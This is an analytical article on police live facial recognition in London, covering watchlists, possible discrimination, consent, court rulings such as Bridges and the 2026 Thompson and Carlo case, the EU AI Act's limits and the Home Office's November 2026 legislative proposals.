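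Chiswick also told her that every list was "bespoke" to its deployment. Garbett found that nearly every new list was longer than the one before, and suspects that the Met keeps adding names to a standard list. In court, Thompson's lawyers pointed to different deployments with lists of exactly the same size. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this, but made no finding. The Met's barrister accepted that people in some categories, such as those wanted by the courts, need no connection to the place where the cameras are. A list can follow the rules and still be much the same from one part of London to another.

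### Does it accelerate discrimination?

Butler claims that LFR "accelerates the discrimination that is already in the system". She told MPs that the police were eight times more likely to stop and search Black men than White men, and 35 times more likely under section 60, a power that lets officers search people in a designated area without suspicion. She gave no source for either ratio. Home Office statistics for England and Wales put the overall search rate for Black people at about four times the White rate in the year to March 2023, down from about nine times in 2019–20. The disparity is not in doubt, but her first figure looks out of date. The official rates cover both sexes, however, so the ratio for men alone could be higher.

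At the hearing, she also asked whether it worried Chiswick that the Met was "institutionally racist, homophobic and misogynistic", as Baroness Casey's 2023 review of the force's culture had found. Chiswick called the report "truly shocking" and said she hoped her careful introduction of LFR was part of the reform. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, rejects the word "institutionally". Casey's findings are a good reason to want outside checks on any new police power, but they are not evidence about the effects of LFR.

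The police reply that matching faces leaves less to an officer's instinct. Chiswick said that officers usually act on suspicion, whereas LFR gives them "a very accurate tool to point them in the right direction". They have a point, since an alert depends on a resemblance to a particular person rather than an officer's hunch about who looks suspicious. But people still decide whom to list, where to put the cameras and whether to act on an alert. If past searches brought more Black people into custody, more of their photographs will be available for watchlists, and the software will look for those people.

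Garbett counted 263 live facial recognition deployments since 2020 in wards where the share of White residents is below the London average, and 180 in wards where it is above. In 2025 the figures were 145 and 86. Westminster had 75 deployments, Croydon 55 and Newham 35, while Brent had 13 and Barnet one.

The Met says it deploys the cameras where crime is. It divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of offences, the harm they caused and how many days they occurred on. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Because the comparison is local, even the quietest parts of London have hotspots. Senior officers choose which eligible sites to use, so the rule cannot explain why Croydon has had 55 deployments and Barnet one. Politics may play some part too, since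 Philp, a Croydon MP, told the debate that he had asked for the trial there.

Garbett's count shows that police use the cameras more in ethnically mixed areas, but she does not adjust for crime levels, and a ward's residents are not the same people as the crowd on its high street. The count is evidence of unequal exposure. To show that LFR makes existing discrimination worse, Butler would also need to know whom officers stop as a result. Officers must record each stop and search and the person's ethnicity, but the mayor told Garbett that they need not record a stop in which they only speak to someone, whether or not LFR prompted it. Butler's claim is plausible, but nobody can properly test it without records of those stops.

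### Consent, signs and number plates

Butler told Chiswick that British policing is by consent, that a picture of a face is like a fingerprint, and that refusing to give one is a choice. She gave the example of a person who covered their face to avoid the cameras and was fined £90. Big Brother Watch's *Stop facial recognition* dates this to January 2019, but says officers stopped the man after he covered his face and fined him when he protested. In a witness statement, Carlo has since described a similar stop at London Bridge in February 2024. She said the officer accepted that people may legally cover their faces but called it "suspicious activity". The judges refused to admit the statement because it did not bear on the legal question before them.

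Chiswick responded for the police that warning signs let people turn back. Met policy also normally requires a notice online beforehand. Garbett says she has seen people outside stations and shopping centres reach the sign too late. The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* reported the same complaint in 2020. Even a well-placed sign gives little choice to a commuter who objects but still has to get to the station.

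Policing by consent usually means that the public as a whole accepts how the police work, and the evidence on that favours the Met. The BBC reported a survey by the mayor's policing office in which 85% of respondents supported using LFR to find serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Local consent is less consistent. Newham council voted against LFR in January 2023, and the Met has used it there 31 times since.

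David Davis was more worried about what the public might come to accept. He told the debate that police introduced automatic number-plate recognition to track IRA terrorists travelling from Liverpool to London, then used it for "a dozen other things" without Parliament's approval. The use of LFR is already starting to widen in a similar way. Theft and related offences are now the most common reason for an LFR arrest. In November 2025 Rowley would not rule out using it at a violent protest, although he said he would be nervous about deterring lawful protesters.

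Police keep records of passing number plates, which makes it easy to find new uses for them, whereas LFR immediately deletes the template of anyone it doesn't match. The Court of Appeal called that deletion "crucial". The explicit requirement for the Met's cameras to delete these templates is in a policy that the force wrote and can revise.

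## Her argument that Parliament never authorised it, and the government's response

Butler told MPs in November 2024 that LFR was a huge change to British democracy "that nobody has consented to", and that Parliament had not consented to it either. She is right that the UK has no legislation specifically on facial recognition, as Sir John Whittingdale confirmed in the same debate by reading out advice from the House of Commons Library. Ministers of both main parties long replied that the police did not need any, because more general laws already allowed them to use LFR and limited how they could use it.

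### What the police rely on

The power comes mainly from the common law, which judges have developed case by case. The police have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and the courts accept that they may collect information for that purpose if their methods are not physically intrusive. According to the Library's advice, the police also rely on an interpretation of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which does not mention LFR.

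Other laws limit how the police can use the technology. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats the numerical template of a face as sensitive data. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires the police to justify interfering with private life, and the Equality Act 2010 requires them to consider how their policies affect different groups. Ministers also issue a Surveillance Camera Code of Practice under a 2012 Act, the College of Policing publishes national guidance, and each force has its own policy.

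The less involved Parliament was in making these rules, the more specific they are to LFR. No Act specifies who can be put on a watchlist or where the cameras can be placed. Butler's complaint is strongest on these two points, which the Met decides in a document it wrote itself.

### What *Bridges* decided

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over its early use of LFR. He lost in the High Court in 2019. The order in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) allowed his appeal on three grounds out of five:

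- He won on ground 1, that the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law".
- He lost on ground 2, that the interference was disproportionate.
- He won on ground 3, that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient.
- He lost on ground 4, about a policy document that the 2018 Act requires, because the deployments he complained of took place before the Act was in force.
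- He won on ground 5, that the force had breached its equality duty. It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Ground 1 matters most for Butler's argument. As Holgate and Farbey recount, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules left too much to individual officers. The force could put people on a watchlist under the heading "other persons where intelligence is required", and it had no criteria for choosing locations. But the court did not say that Parliament had to fix this, and better police policies, which could be local, would be enough.

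Both sides can quote the ruling because the court held that the police have the power to use LFR but that South Wales Police's rules for using it were inadequate.

Chris Philp went further in the 2024 debate, saying he thought *Bridges* had set a standard of no more than one false positive in 1,000. The order contains no such figure, and neither does Holgate and Farbey's account of the ruling on private life. The High Court had said in 2019 that the legal framework did not need to specify the software's sensitivity settings, and the Court of Appeal did not want to be too prescriptive about new policies. Ground 5 concerned errors, but it required the police to check for bias rather than to stay below a particular error rate. Philp was speaking from memory and almost certainly misremembered. If he had been right, the courts would already have imposed one of the limits that Butler wanted from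 regulation.

### The challenge to the Met's policy

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch brought the second major case in May 2024, three months after officers wrongly stopped Thompson. The Met had already decided to review its LFR policy and asked the court to pause the case during the review. It accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could make the policy seem more permissive than the force intended. The new policy took effect in September. Thompson and Carlo then dropped their challenge to the old one as part of the settlement with Thompson, so no court has ruled on the policy that applied when officers stopped him.

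The remaining case was narrow. The claimants accepted that the Met had the legal power to use LFR and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. One of their two grounds concerned the right to private life, and the other concerned freedom of expression and assembly, since Carlo feared that LFR would deter people from protesting. Both depended on whether the new policy left officers so much discretion that they could use LFR arbitrarily.

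The judges dismissed both grounds on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary, the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows LFR in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone the police want will be in a particular place. It also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires an authorising officer to judge each deployment proportionate. The judges called this "a far cry" from relying on an officer's hunch. They refused to admit expert reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, which the claimants had wanted to use to show that the Met could choose almost any busy part of London for LFR.

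Sir Mark Rowley responded that the court had been clear that "our use of Live Facial Recognition is lawful" (Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). His claim is broader than the court's decision. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the judges assessed the wording of the policy and did not decide whether LFR was necessary or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. They also declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon because that would involve speculation. The claimants brought no separate claim under the equality duty. The judgment covers only the Met's policy, so another force with looser rules could still lose a legal challenge.

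Thompson said he intended to appeal, but no outcome is known. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo said the appeal would seek to reserve LFR for "the most serious cases". That will be difficult on the grounds they argued, because Bridges's lawyers had also wanted watchlists limited to serious criminals, and neither court in that case thought the law required it.

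### What the courts cannot settle

Holgate and Farbey said that the merits of LFR were not a matter for them. They therefore did not answer Butler's point about consent, which is democratic rather than legal.

Parliament passed the Terrorism Act 2000, which let officers search people without suspicion, but in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that those search powers breached the right to private life because they depended on an officer's hunch. The Met's LFR policy passed a similar test, although no MP had ever voted on it. Legislation would therefore not guarantee good rules, but it would mean that elected politicians had decided whether the police should scan crowds at all. The Commons first debated police facial recognition in 2024, eight years after the Met first used LFR.

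Butler objected to giving the Met additional powers while it was in special measures, where the inspectorate had placed it in June 2022. That objection no longer applies, because the inspectorate took the force out of special measures in January 2025, about two months after she spoke. Even when she made it, the objection conflicted with the police's position that LFR relies on powers they already have, which would mean there was no new power for MPs to withhold.

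She also complained that there was "no judicial oversight" to stop the police lowering the threshold. Judges can review LFR after someone sues, as they did in both cases, but *Bridges* took years and the second case ended more than two years after Thompson's stop. Butler was interested in requiring a judge's approval before the police use LFR.

### What the EU rules say

The EU rules allow more than Butler's example of a missing person suggests. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

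- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life or physical safety
- finding someone suspected or convicted of an offence on a list that includes murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The police need approval beforehand, but an independent administrative authority can give it instead of a judge. In urgent cases they can start without approval, provided they apply for it within 24 hours. In other respects the Act is stricter than Butler's summary. The police can use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically targeting, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and they cannot use it unless their country has passed a law allowing it.

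Philp argued that under the EU's rules the police would not have arrested the rape suspects whom LFR had caught in Croydon. Rape is on the EU's list of qualifying offences, so the police could have sought permission to look for those men, but they would have had to target them specifically. The Met found at least one of them because he happened to walk past a camera that was checking faces against a long watchlist. Philp was right that the EU rules would prevent many chance finds like this, but wrong that they protect rapists as a category. The rules would also prevent police from using LFR for ordinary theft.

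Some critics of LFR think the EU rules are too weak. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises the government not to copy them, calling the safeguards "at best vague" and easy to get around.

### From existing law to a new law

The new government elected in July 2024 did not immediately change the official position. Siân Berry, a Green MP, told the November debate that she had asked for legislation in a written question. The government replied that data protection, equality and human rights law already governed LFR, along with police guidance. Philp, now in opposition, was slightly more flexible. If there were to be national rules, he preferred to let ministers make regulations, which they could update as the technology changed.

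The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025. Its *Options assessment* described oversight of the technology as a patchwork, "fragmented and difficult to understand". When Computer Weekly asked the Home Office why it now wanted a specific framework, the department denied that its view had changed and pointed to the 2024 debate, in which the policing minister, Diana Johnson, had discussed reviewing facial recognition. The denial is unconvincing given the answer Berry received. The foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* says the government had spent a year listening to police, civil society groups, academics and regulators. Butler was one of many critics, and there is no evidence that she caused the change.

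The government expanded LFR without waiting for the new law. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* traces the expansion to the summer of 2024, when Keir Starmer promised wider use after the riots. A year later, the Home Office funded ten vans for seven forces. On 26 January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced 40 more. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the timing "especially egregious".

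That criticism is fair, because a consultation held after such an announcement can still influence the rules but hardly the decision on whether the police should have the technology. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office expected any new laws to take about two years, and that Liberty wanted the expansion halted during the consultation.

### The proposals of November 2026

The government published its response on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the government now intends to legislate, with "specific powers and obligations" for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would cover England and Wales,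 and the government plans to put it in the Police Reform Bill. The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

According to the Home Office news story, the watchdog could "potentially stop forces" from using the technology. It could do so only in extreme cases, through a court injunction, after a force had failed to comply. The watchdog would also help ministers draw up a statutory code of practice that every force must follow. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

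The law would also require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office explains as using it only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Bridges's lawyers argued for a similar safeguard in 2019, requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought might be there, but the courts considered it unnecessary. The Home Office's "could be" is a much weaker test. The Met's watchlists are so long that officers could believe this about almost any busy street in London, so the strength of the safeguard will depend on the bill's wording. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism* (2026) quotes Sarah Jones, the policing minister, saying that she would not expect police to use LFR over an unpaid parking fine, which rules out very little.

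Independent testing for bias by age, sex or race would become a clear requirement. The Home Office says the algorithm in the LFR vans it funds has already been independently tested. But the results depend heavily on the threshold, so testing protects people only if forces must then use suitable settings. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum threshold.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans as a step towards a clear legal basis. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also listed what was missing. He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards would emerge. He also asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, whether the new body would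 have enough resources, and how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses.

The most important question for Butler's argument is which safeguards will be in the Act and which will be in the code. MPs can amend a bill line by line, but they usually have much less control over a code. If the bill contains only general principles and leaves watchlists, locations and thresholds to the code, Parliament will have authorised LFR without deciding much about how the police use it.

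Privacy groups still called the cameras "an indiscriminate tool", according to TechRadar. The plans also omit the pause that both leading campaign groups had requested. Liberty had wanted the Met to stop until the framework was in place. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that Big Brother Watch wanted the force to stop deploying fixed cameras until Parliament had legislated. Liberty, which represented Bridges, had noted in its consultation response that more than five years had passed since his victory.

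### Set against what Butler asked for

| Butler's request or concern | Home Office announcement, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legally binding regulation | A specific law and a statutory code |
| An immediate stop, in the joint call of 2023 | No pause, and more vans |
| Parliament's consent | Legislation, so MPs would get a vote |
| Judicial oversight | Court injunctions in extreme cases; no mention of a judge approving deployments |
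| Considering limits like the EU's | "Intelligence led" and proportionate use; no list of qualifying offences |
| Officers lowering the threshold | Bias testing; no minimum threshold |
| A demographic breakdown of watchlists | Not mentioned |
| Shops wrongly treating people as shoplifters | A separate code for businesses |

The proposals come closest to what Butler wanted on regulation and a vote in Parliament, and are furthest from it on prior approval. An injunction could restrain a force that persistently broke the rules, but it would come too late for the people the force had already stopped. A judge who had to approve a deployment could ask about its watchlist and threshold beforehand. Prior approval would take up police time and probably lead to fewer arrests, and the government has not said whether it considered and rejected the idea.

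The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November, when Webster said he looked forward to seeing it, and did not appear to have done so by early December. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, will examine police technology including LFR, which gives MPs another chance to question the plans.

Use of LFR has grown throughout the campaign. Butler said in the 2024 debate that seven forces were using it, and the number had almost doubled by March 2026. Transport for London began a trial on the Underground in August, which Big Brother Watch (2026) called a "dystopian expansion". In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) carried reports that the Met would put permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December. Those cameras would operate under the existing patchwork of laws and the Met's own policy.

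Butler is not known to have responded publicly to the November proposals. If the bill reaches the Commons, she will be able to vote on it. That vote would come at least ten years after the Met first used LFR.
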